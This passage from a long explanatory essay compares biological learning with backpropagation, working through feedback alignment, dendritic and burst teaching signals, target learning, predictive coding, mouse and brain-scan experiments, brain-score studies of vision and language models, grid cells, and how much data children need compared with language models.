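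The second weight has moved from 2 towards the sign of the feedback weight. In larger networks, many weights shift this way at once, until the forward weights resemble the random feedback weights closely enough for the errors to change the weights in roughly the right direction. Lillicrap and colleagues called this feedback alignment.

John Kolen and Jordan Pollack suggested in 1994 that the backward weights could learn too. If a forward weight and the matching backward weight receive the same changes, and both also decay a little at each step, the difference between them shrinks, and neither synapse needs information about the other's strength. For example, weights of 2 and −1 start 3 apart, but if they decay by 1 per cent per step, they are about 0.15 apart after 300 steps.

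Both methods deal with weight transport. They leave open how a neuron would carry a signed error without disturbing its ordinary activity.

### Errors in dendrites and in bursts

Pyramidal cells could keep the two kinds of signal apart. Sensory input mostly arrives near the cell body, while much of the feedback from higher areas arrives at the distant apical dendrites. *Dendritic error backpropagation* (2018) describes a model in which nearby inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that usually reaches these dendrites. They cannot cancel unexpected feedback, and the voltage it leaves in the dendrites acts as an error signal for that pyramidal cell alone.

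In the chain, suppose the output has an activity of 1 and sends it back to the intermediate unit's dendrite over a weight of 2. The dendrite receives 2, which the inhibitory neuron has learned to cancel by sending −2. When a teacher forces the output down to its target of 0, the feedback drops to 0 but the inhibition initially stays at −2, so the dendrite's total is −2. This is the slope from the backpropagation calculation with its sign reversed, so it points towards a lower error. The model needs no separate phases because forward and backward signals occupy different parts of the cell at the same time.

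Burst models offer another way for one neuron to carry two signals. A pyramidal cell can fire single spikes or quick bursts, and input to its apical dendrites makes bursts more likely. In a 2021 model by Alexandre Payeur and colleagues, the number of firing events (single spikes or bursts) carries the forward message, and the fraction that are bursts carries the teaching signal. If a cell normally bursts in 20 per cent of its events, a rise to 30 per cent strengthens its active synapses and a fall to 10 per cent weakens them. The teaching signal can therefore be positive or negative even though firing rates are never below zero.

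Greedy, Zhu and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*. In their theory, feedback through particular types of inhibitory neuron controls how excitable the dendrites are, and so whether the cell bursts. The theory predicts that these inhibitory neurons limit how many independent error signals can reach an area, which would be one reason the density of these neurons varies across the cortex.

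### Targets instead of errors

In target learning, feedback gives a neuron a target level of activity, and its synapses change until the neuron reaches that level without the feedback. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reducing the feedback needed to achieve a desired pattern of activity.

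With the second weight at 2, the chain produces the target output of 0 only if the intermediate unit's activity is 0. Its activity is 0.5, so feedback pushes it down by 0.5. The first weight then falls towards 0, and the push needed gets smaller as it falls.

This correction of 0.5 is a quarter of the backpropagation slope of 2. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by the second weight, because changing a unit with a stronger influence on the output reduces the error more. Target learning divides the error by that weight, because such a unit needs a smaller change to correct the output. Meulemans, Tristany Farinha and colleagues showed that a form of target learning called deep feedback control approximates Gauss–Newton optimization, which sizes each change according to how strongly the output responds to it. Target learning can therefore be as principled as gradient descent even though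 it produces different changes.

The brain would need a way to find the targets. Target propagation, a family of methods, learns a second set of weights that estimates which activity in one layer would produce a given activity in the next. Deep feedback control uses a control loop, like a thermostat's, that keeps adjusting the feedback until the output is right.

### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

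In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of another, and the network settles into the pattern of activity that makes the prediction errors as small as possible overall. In the chain, with the output held at its target of 0 and the intermediate activity written as *a*, the total to minimize is:

½ × (*a* − 0.5)² + ½ × (0 − 2*a*)²

The first term keeps *a* near the 0.5 that the input predicts, and the second pulls it towards 0, where it would predict the output correctly. The minimum is at *a* = 0.1, where the prediction errors are −0.4 at the intermediate unit and −0.2 at the output. Each weight changes by the error at the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from, so the first weight changes by −0.4 and the second by −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02. Both changes depend only on signals at the two ends of the connection. If the network applied these changes in full, its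 output would fall from 1 to about 0.2.

In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues gave the name prospective configuration to learning in which a network's activity changes first and its weights then change to support the new activity. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the new activity follows. Song and colleagues argued that changing the activity first reduces the damage that new learning does to earlier learning, because the network can adjust other connections to compensate.

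These methods are hard to classify. When the pull from the target is weak, predictive coding makes nearly the same changes as backpropagation, and some researchers count it as a biological version of the algorithm. Beumer instead groups it with target learning, because activity moves to a new state during learning. The labels matter less than how far a neuron's activity moves when feedback arrives and how that distance depends on the neuron's influence, both of which can be measured.

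### How far the alternatives have scaled

In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues compared feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation with backpropagation. All the methods did well on handwritten digits, but the alternatives fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet by learning the backward weights, partly with Kolen and Pollack's rule. Much of feedback alignment's poor performance therefore seems to come from its random feedback, and a network can do well without copying its weights.

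Predictive coding has matched backpropagation on small colour photographs in networks a few layers deep, but has tended to lose accuracy in deeper ones. A method published in 2025 trained predictive coding networks more than a hundred layers deep, though on simple image tasks. Work on prospective configuration and deep feedback control has mostly used small networks. Payeur and colleagues tested a simplified version of their burst rule on photographs, treating groups of neurons as units. Greedy and colleagues report that networks trained with their own burst rule learn complex image recognition and tasks with rewards.

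None of this work approaches the scale of a modern language model. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) survey the field in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* and find that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They point out that hardware is partly responsible, because the chips that train large networks are suited to dense calculations on many examples at once and are inefficient at the scattered local updates that many brain-inspired rules use. Poor scaling on these chips is therefore weaker evidence about what a brain could do than it first appears.

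### Eight or ten neurons in a mouse

A teaching signal is hard to recognise in a brain because nobody knows which neurons should become more active for performance to improve. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT solved this by deciding which neurons these would be. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) connected a few neurons in a mouse's cortex to a display, so they knew exactly how each neuron affected success. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

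In each of six mice, the experimenters chose eight or ten pyramidal cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups. Activity in the first group (P+) turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second (P−) turned it away. A mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. The experimenters set the threshold for success so that a mouse would succeed by chance about half the time.

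Over two weeks, the mice improved from 63 per cent success in the first eight days to 80 per cent in the last six. In the preprint, the P+ cells kept roughly their original activity while the P− cells became less active, although MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes the mice as learning to switch on the right neurons. The two groups of cells were intermingled and started out equally active, so a general rise or fall in the area's activity could not explain the improvement.

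Francioni and colleagues measured calcium, which rises when a cell is active, at two points on each cell's apical trunk. One was near the cell body, as a proxy for it, and the other was far out. The two signals usually rose together but not always in proportion, so for each event the researchers calculated how much the distant signal differed from what they would expect given the near one. Using this difference, a simple classifier could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials 63 per cent of the time and tell whether a trial was about to succeed 57 per cent of the time, against roughly 50 per cent by chance.

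When the pattern was turning towards the target and the error was shrinking, the distant signal was relatively larger in P+ cells and relatively smaller in P− cells. When the pattern was turning away and the error was growing, the reverse was true. If the cortex broadcast a single error signal, the dendrites of both groups should have responded in the same way. The opposite responses appeared in all six mice, and also in cells whose near signal was the same in both kinds of period. The distant signal therefore has the form of a vectorized teaching signal, because it differs between neurons according to what they contribute.

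The dendritic signals differed from classical backpropagation in one respect, because they tracked how the error was changing rather than how large it was. In the chain, an output stuck at 1 with a target of 0 keeps sending back a slope of 2, whereas a signal that tracked the change in error would stay at zero.

To test whether learning needs the dendritic signals, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the outermost layer of the cortex while other mice did the task. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate was 51 per cent in the first eight days and 56 per cent in the last six, neither reliably above chance. But the light also cut the rate of activity near the cell bodies to about a fifth. The researchers had recalibrated the display to this lower activity, so the task did not start out harder, but a mostly silent circuit might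 fail to learn for many reasons. A better test would remove the difference in dendritic signals without changing the cells' firing.

The opposite signs might instead mean that the dendrites carry commands for what to do now, with no instruction about which synapses to change. P+ activity turns the pattern towards the target, so any dendritic input that drove P+ cells would tend to coincide with a shrinking error, and input that drove P− cells with a growing one. The comparison at equal near signals counts against a simple version of this explanation, but Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals serve learning and how much they serve moment-to-moment computation. They also do not know whether the signals come from higher areas, neuromodulators or the local circuit.

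### Gradients and brain scans

If the human cortex ran backpropagation, a wave of teaching signals should start in high-level areas and move down after the first wave of activity. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for that second wave in recordings of people looking at photographs. Functional MRI showed where the brain was active in eight people, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, showed when it was active in four others.

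The researchers ran the same photographs through artificial vision networks and recorded each layer's forward activity and the gradients that backpropagation would use to change the network. They then fitted a linear map, which predicts the brain's response from a weighted sum of the network's values, and tested it on photographs left out of the fit. Most of the detailed analysis concerned DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, but they repeated the main comparisons on seven other models.

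The forward activity matched brain activity in the expected order. Early layers best predicted activity in areas near the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and later layers best predicted activity in areas further away, although the correlation between distance and layer was modest (0.35). In the MEG recordings, early layers matched brain activity sooner than later layers did.

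Gradients also predicted brain responses in all eight models. They improved on predictions from forward activity alone, mostly in higher visual areas and between about 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But their order did not fit backpropagation. Gradients from later layers tended to best match earlier visual areas (a correlation of −0.27). The gradients of all layers also matched the brain best at the same moment as the last layer's forward activity, whereas in backpropagation they would peak after it, one layer at a time.

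The success of a linear map is weak evidence that a brain contains gradients. In the chain, with the weights fixed and a target of 0, the slope at the intermediate unit is always twice the output, so a brain area that only represented the output would track this slope perfectly without ever learning anything. Checking that gradients add to the prediction from forward activity only partly solves this problem, because a gradient is built from products of activities and weights and can contain information about an image that a weighted sum of forward activity misses.

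The wrong order is harder to explain away, though what it rules out depends on what the viewers were learning. Nobody told them when they made an error, and their task differed from the one the networks had trained on. In the MRI study, they had to say whether they had seen each picture before, so they were forming memories, but the gradients came from the networks' own objectives. The viewers' teaching signals might have been faint or absent, or might have served a different objective. MRI and MEG also cannot separate a cell's dendrites from its body, and the signals that Harnett's laboratory found were differences between the two. Raugel and colleagues conclude that if the brain uses gradients, they do not appear where and when backpropagation predicts. This is stronger evidence against theories in which a separate stream of errors travels down through the visual areas than against theories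 in which the error is never a separate signal.

### The case that the neocortex approximates backpropagation

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that every neuron represents the current state of the world, first as the network predicts it and then as it turns out to be. In this theory, the error is the difference between neural activity at those two moments, and no neuron represents it.

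The idea depends on the two-way connections common in the neocortex. Input spreads up through the layers and produces a prediction, and the units that predict also send activity back down. The actual outcome then changes the activity at the top. This change spreads down the same connections, so a lower neuron that contributed to a wrong prediction becomes more or less active than it was a moment before. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that this difference in activity approximates the gradient from backpropagation.

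He locates the alternation in a loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Some thalamic cells receive many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas, which he thinks carry the prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from lower areas. These inputs fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and he thinks they carry the outcome. A full cycle of prediction and outcome would last about 200 milliseconds.

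A synapse must then detect whether activity rose or fell within the cycle. The proposed rule is:

change in strength = (sender × receiver, at the outcome) − (sender × receiver, at the prediction)

If both cells double their activity from 1 to 2, the change is 4 − 1 = 3. If both halve it from 2 to 1, the change is −3. Steady activity produces no change, however high it is. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes compete inside the synapse, a fast one that strengthens it and a slow one that weakens it.

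Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the rule in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the sending fibres for 200 milliseconds, at 25 or 50 pulses per second in each half, with a matching current in the receiving cell, and repeated this ten times. About half an hour later, responses were 42 per cent larger if the rate had risen and 27 per cent smaller if it had fallen. Neither steady rate produced a reliable change. A Hebbian rule that responds to total activity would predict the most strengthening at a steady 50 pulses per second, and could not explain why reversing the order of the two rates reversed the effect.

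The result is striking, but the slices came from the hippocampus of mice about two and a half weeks old, and the theory is about the neocortex. The receiving cells also often fired less than the experimenters intended. Because the experiment imposed the rise and fall from outside, it cannot show that activity in a living cortex goes through a prediction phase and then an outcome phase.

O'Reilly's broadest argument is that nothing except backpropagation has trained networks to anything like human ability, so the neocortex must approximate it. He calls this "essentially an open-and-shut case". But he is inferring a shared method from a shared result, and Al Mubasher and Awad's point about hardware could explain why engineers find backpropagation best even if other methods work well in cells. Still, the argument sets a useful standard, because any rival theory has to explain how learning coordinates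 many layers, which simple Hebbian rules do not.

O'Reilly also objects to theories with explicit errors, including the usual form of predictive coding. These theories need separate populations of neurons for predictions, outcomes and errors, with separate pathways between them, and he sees no significant evidence of this separation in the densely interconnected cortex. In standard predictive coding, only errors travel up to higher areas, yet recordings show that those areas represent the things an animal sees. Dendritic theories partly avoid this objection because they put the error in a compartment of the same cell. The signals in Harnett's experiment are not clear evidence for O'Reilly's theory, although they followed a change over time. They tracked whether the error on the screen was growing or shrinking over two-second periods, whereas his theory relies on the difference between a prediction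 and its outcome, about a tenth of a second apart.

### The case for target learning

de Haan and colleagues start from the synapse and reach the opposite conclusion. They modelled how calcium changes individual synapses on a pyramidal cell, then tested the cell model in slices of mouse cortex. According to de Haan (2024), in *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation*, input to the apical dendrites guided changes at synapses near the cell body, and it also made the cell fire more. The second effect is the important one. In most biological versions of backpropagation, the teaching signal is small and leaves the cell's activity nearly unchanged. In target learning, the signal works by moving that activity.

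They then compared simulated networks with recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. The cortex sometimes spontaneously replays its response to an image, which the group calls reactivation. Activity before and during reactivation matched the target-learning networks better than the backpropagation ones. In related work from the same group, Beumer found that reactivations predicted how later responses to the image would change, and that activity had different dynamics during reactivation than during viewing. *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex* concludes that learning of this kind cannot easily be recast as backpropagation.

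Much depends on whether the cortex learns during reactivations. Beumer argues that reactivations causally shape later responses, but they may predict changes in those responses without causing them. Blocking reactivations would be a stronger test. The evidence also comes from one group of collaborators, who have presented much of it in conference abstracts and a master's thesis. Their main test does not rule out O'Reilly's theory, in which activity also changes when the outcome arrives.

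### An experiment that would separate them

Jang and colleagues' result, which O'Reilly cites as support for backpropagation, fits target learning equally well. If feedback raises a neuron's activity towards a target, a synapse that strengthens when activity rises will help the neuron reach the target without feedback next time. Francioni and colleagues also consider their dendritic signals compatible with a form of target propagation. To distinguish the theories, an experiment has to vary something for which they predict different effects.

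The two-weight chain suggests one such quantity, the influence of a neuron on the output. Suppose the second weight doubles from 2 to 4 while the output error stays at 1. The theories predict these corrections at the intermediate unit, ignoring their signs:

| Theory | Second weight 2 | Second weight 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 4 |
| Target learning | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Predictive coding | 0.4 | 0.24 |
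| Feedback alignment, backward weight 1 | 1 | 1 |

Harnett's method could test this because the experimenters set the second weight, which is how far the display turns for a given change in activity. They could train mice with one value of this weight, double it, wait for performance to settle so that the feedback pathways had time to adapt, and compare dendritic signals at moments with the same error and the same rate of change. A larger signal would favour backpropagation, and a smaller one would favour target learning. Recording the cell bodies at the same time would show whether feedback changes the neuron's firing or stays in the dendrite as a separate error.

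The measurement would be difficult. In the preprint, the average dendritic signals of the two groups differed by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation across hundreds of recordings, so detecting a doubling or halving of that difference would probably take many more than six mice. The brain might also adjust the overall strength of its feedback when the display becomes more sensitive, which would hide the effect. Giving some neurons more influence than others within one session would not solve this problem, because with a single output both theories predict that feedback divides among the neurons in the same proportions. A display with two independent outputs could work better, because the theories would then predict different patterns of corrections across neurons as well as different sizes.

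## Do trained networks represent the world as brains do?

A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something, such as the object in a picture. Researchers can compare the representations of a brain and a network without knowing how either learned. They show the same pictures or sentences to both, record their activity, and measure how similar it is. High similarity has led some researchers to propose that brains and networks also share an objective or a way of computing.

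### Measuring similarity

The most common way to compare a network with a brain is to use an encoding model. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activities to the responses of a small patch of a person's brain, then use the same weights to predict how the patch will respond to new pictures. They often call the correlation between the predicted and measured responses a brain score.

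Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and the best fit to the first set of pictures is 2A − B. Four new pictures give these results:

| New picture | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted response (2A − B) | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chair | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Face | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The predictions and the measurements both average 2.5. For each picture, we multiply the prediction's difference from 2.5 by the measurement's difference from 2.5. The products add up to 3. A perfect match would have given 5, so the correlation is 3/5 = 0.6.

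Real networks have thousands of units, so a weighted sum of their activations can fit the noise in the recordings. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the model only on stimuli they didn't use to fit it.

Noise would also keep even a perfect model's score below 1. The best achievable score is the noise ceiling, which researchers often estimate by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. If that prediction gives a correlation of 0.75, a network that scores 0.6 has a normalised score of 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

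Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without fitting any weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the two patterns of activity are, first in the network and then in the brain. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. If a network and a brain area each respond similarly to a dog and a cat but differently to a car, the score is high, even if no single unit behaves like any neuron.

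*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that different measures can lead to different conclusions about which systems are alike. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) checked several measures by giving language models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of the sentences that people had read. The score of an encoding model dropped clearly, as it should, but another popular measure, centred kernel alignment, produced similar scores for random strings and real sentences.

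### From object recognition to language

The ventral visual stream is a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to whole objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of monkeys' IT neurons, although none of the networks had been trained on brain data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons' activity better than one trained directly to predict it. Many researchers concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped the visual stream.

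Engineers built some of the resemblance into the networks. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the design of such networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who proposed that some cells in V1 combine the signals of simpler ones. Networks with this kind of layered structure can match the brain fairly well before any training.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language but barely to music or arithmetic. They compared 43 models with three sets of recordings. The best model was GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, which reached the noise ceiling in one dataset. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models also scored well, which led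 to speculation that the architecture itself was brain-like.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that language models correspond somewhat to the brain's language network, but not one-to-one. Language models also learn things that aren't part of human linguistic ability, such as where a line of text will break.

### Do better models still become more brain-like?

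The trend that Yamins found no longer holds in vision. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks had become worse at predicting IT neurons as they became more accurate. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues put the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best models explained around half of the variation in neural activity. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpassed people at classifying ImageNet photographs, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

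One group of researchers suspects that the newer networks rely on cues that people don't use. In an online game, they had people mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, then compared those parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement was lower for the most accurate networks, some of which used backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people do, the networks became a better match to neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

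The networks in that comparison differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves so that they could vary size and data separately. In their results the match to neurons levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The match to behaviour, measured by which objects primates confuse with one another, kept rising along this curve:

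behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations. The score approaches 1 very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation, so predicting near-perfect behaviour requires a long extrapolation.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, did find that larger models match the human brain better. They trained versions of the vision network DINOv3 with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights, and the average correlation rose from 0.096 to 0.107, a small gain for fifty times as many weights. The gain came mainly in high-level areas such as the prefrontal cortex, whereas Linsley's group studied IT in monkeys. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) also reports, from 594 vision models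 and 36 language models, that better models match brains more closely, with diminishing returns. The evidence conflicts on whether the match is still rising slowly, has stopped rising or is falling, but in all of these studies large gains in performance no longer bring large gains in similarity.

In language models, brain scores level off early in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight models at 34 points in their training and found that brain scores peaked after about 8 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of the total. The scores tracked the models' grammatical ability more closely than their reasoning and world knowledge, which kept improving.

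Larger language models give the encoding model more input features, which may explain why they once seemed to match the brain better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which controlling for the number of features shrank or even reversed the larger models' advantage. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 billion do noticeably worse.

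### High scores from simple features

A network could also score well by tracking something that has little to do with understanding language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the three datasets that Schrimpf's group used.

In the main dataset, people read short passages and had one brain scan after each sentence. Brain signals change slowly, so scans of neighbouring sentences resemble each other. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the fitting set and the test set at random, which often put one sentence in the fitting set and its neighbour in the test set. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no linguistic information. When sentences were assigned at random, this model outscored GPT2-XL.

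They then held out whole passages. Two features, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, accounted for at least 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. For the trained model, they added a third feature, word vectors that do not change with context, and the three together accounted for 81 per cent of the model's predictive success in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. In the second dataset, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent, and in the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

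AlKhamissi and colleagues responded with a stricter test that held out whole topics. Trained models' scores fell by half, and untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones. Holding out topics deals with the problem of neighbouring sentences but not with length and position, because passages on every topic have a first and a last sentence. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that untrained networks scored best when they could combine words and had information about word order. They interpret this as evidence that the brain integrates context, but the same result would be expected if position drives the scores.

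More recent work with stricter controls has found a smaller effect. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) reports positive scores in about half of 11,232 comparisons across three datasets. Only 67 of 432 summary results held up against matched controls, and none came from the third dataset.

The best reply to these criticisms comes from experiments that intervene on brain activity or on the models. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the brain's language network, and the sentences did so in people whose data the researchers had not used to build the model. All the sentences were six words long, so their length cannot explain the result. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to lose their match to brain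 recordings while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the match.

These results are good evidence that models and brains share information that matters for language, but they don't show that both produce it by the same computation. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, who argue that models predict brain activity because the two contain many of the same features, not because both have the objective of predicting the next word.

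### Where people and networks come apart

Brain scores usually come from natural stimuli, in which many cues occur together. A photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a network that relies on fur could predict activity in a brain area that represents shape. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and proposed testing networks as psychologists test people, by changing one factor at a time. In one such experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a cat's outline the skin of an elephant. People mostly called it a cat, while standard networks mostly called it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues list many other findings about human vision that networks fail to reproduce, including effects that depend on the relations between an object's parts.

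Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network is evidence only against that network. Some failures are smaller in newer networks. In 2023 a Google vision network with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for people. But each repair addresses one known failure, and high brain scores had not revealed these failures.

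Model metamers are a more general test. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) started with a noise image and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a photograph of, for example, a dog. The network then classified the altered noise as a dog. If that layer kept the same information as human vision, people should have seen a dog too. For the later layers of many networks, people often could not recognise the images at all, and neither could other networks. Some changes to training made the images easier for people to recognise, but did not close the gap between people and the networks. A network's brain score also poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were.

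Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Among the models that best matched the scans, one was trained to fill in missing parts of videos, one to match pictures with captions, and one to work out three-dimensional shape. These models matched the scans about equally well, so a close match is little evidence for any one training objective.

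The researchers then looked at how well each model matched every other visual area. A good model of V1 should match higher areas less well, because those areas represent more complex features. In people, each area had a stable pattern of similarity to the others, but no model fully reproduced these patterns. The video models had the highest scores overall but were among the worst at this in most areas. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network may be useful for predicting brain activity without being a model of how the brain computes.

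### Grid cells

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many locations that form a regular hexagonal pattern. In 2018 two groups trained networks to track position from their own speed and direction, a task called path integration, and the networks developed units that resembled grid cells. This suggested that the brain has grid cells because they are a good solution to that task.

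Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the conclusion in 2022. They trained many networks in path integration, and most learned the task without developing grid cells. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) summarises the requirements for producing grid cells, which included particular training settings and a particular output target. The network had to reproduce artificial place cells whose activity had a central peak surrounded by a dip. Real place cells are not known to have this shape, so the grid may have come from the researchers' choice of target rather than from the task. Even Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, obtained grid cells only "under a proper setting of training parameters".

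Later models rely less on such choices. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), a general rule inside the network produces the grid, with no extra term in the error. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews several models and finds that requiring an efficient code for position produces hexagonal patterns, while adding path integration lines up their axes, as in the brain. This supports the original idea better than one successful network could. However, according to the review, none of these models has been shown to update its position as detailed models of the brain circuit do, using cells that respond to both location and direction. A network can therefore reproduce the brain's map without reproducing the mechanism that updates the animal's position on it.

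### From similar representations to similar learning

Apart from the attempt to match gradients to brain scans, this research compares what systems have learned, not how they learned it. Suppose a program has to fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Gradient descent will find a slope of 2, and so will algebra or a procedure that makes random changes and keeps those that reduce the error. Nobody could tell from the slope which method found it.

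Brains and networks both adapt to a world with strong regularities. Höfling and colleagues suggest that these regularities lead both to similar general-purpose representations, though they may use them for different computations. Experiments that change the training data support this explanation. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits barely improved a network's match to the brain, while training on varied photographs improved it greatly. Raugel and colleagues kept the architecture and the number of images fixed and found that a network's similarity to the brain depended on whether it was trained on everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells.

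Networks and brains therefore resemble each other at least partly because they learn from similar data. This gives us reason to expect a network trained on everyday scenes to represent some of their features as people do. But many learning rules could pick up the same regularities, so the resemblance is little reason to expect that networks and brains use the same rule. Comparing existing models doesn't help much with this question, since nearly all of them learned by backpropagation. A better test would be to train identical networks on the same pictures, using backpropagation for one, feedback alignment for another and target learning for a third, and check whether their brain scores differ.

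The order in which representations appear during training is closer to being evidence about learning. Raugel and colleagues found that DINOv3 matched sensory areas early in training and prefrontal areas much later. The areas it matched last were also the ones that expand most between infancy and adulthood. This could mean that networks and children learn to see in a similar order. But the recordings came from adults, and any system that builds complex features out of simple ones has to learn the simple ones first. Brain recordings from children of different ages would show whether the order is the same.

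## How does learning in animals differ from learning in machines, and do the differences limit machines?

A network and a brain need very different amounts of experience and energy to learn, even when they end up with similar representations. A language model's weights also normally stop changing once its developer releases it, while an animal learns all its life. Critics of current AI conclude from differences like these that machines trained this way will always lack something that animals have.

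### Words heard and words read

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total by age 13 at less than 100 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since a teenager would have to take in about 250 million words in about six years. But even if these estimates are off by several times, the error is small compared with the gap between people and machines. A model trained on 10 trillion words is trained on 100,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

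Children also see and touch the things people talk about, so a word count leaves out most of their data. Yann LeCun, who pioneered image-recognition networks, has calculated that the optic nerves deliver about 10^14 bytes in the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. That is more than the text of 10 trillion words, although much of the visual data is repetitive. Sight cannot explain the whole gap, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

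The yearly BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from a childlike amount of text, with training limited to 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90 per cent, and their pooled answers score 96 per cent.

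Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" and leave the first in place. Small GPT-2 models hardly beat chance on such questions, whatever text they trained on. The word limits also understate how much text the models process, because the rules since 2025 allow ten passes over the same text, so a model with 100 million words may process a billion. Wilcox (2025), who helped organise the first round, concluded that models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for people.

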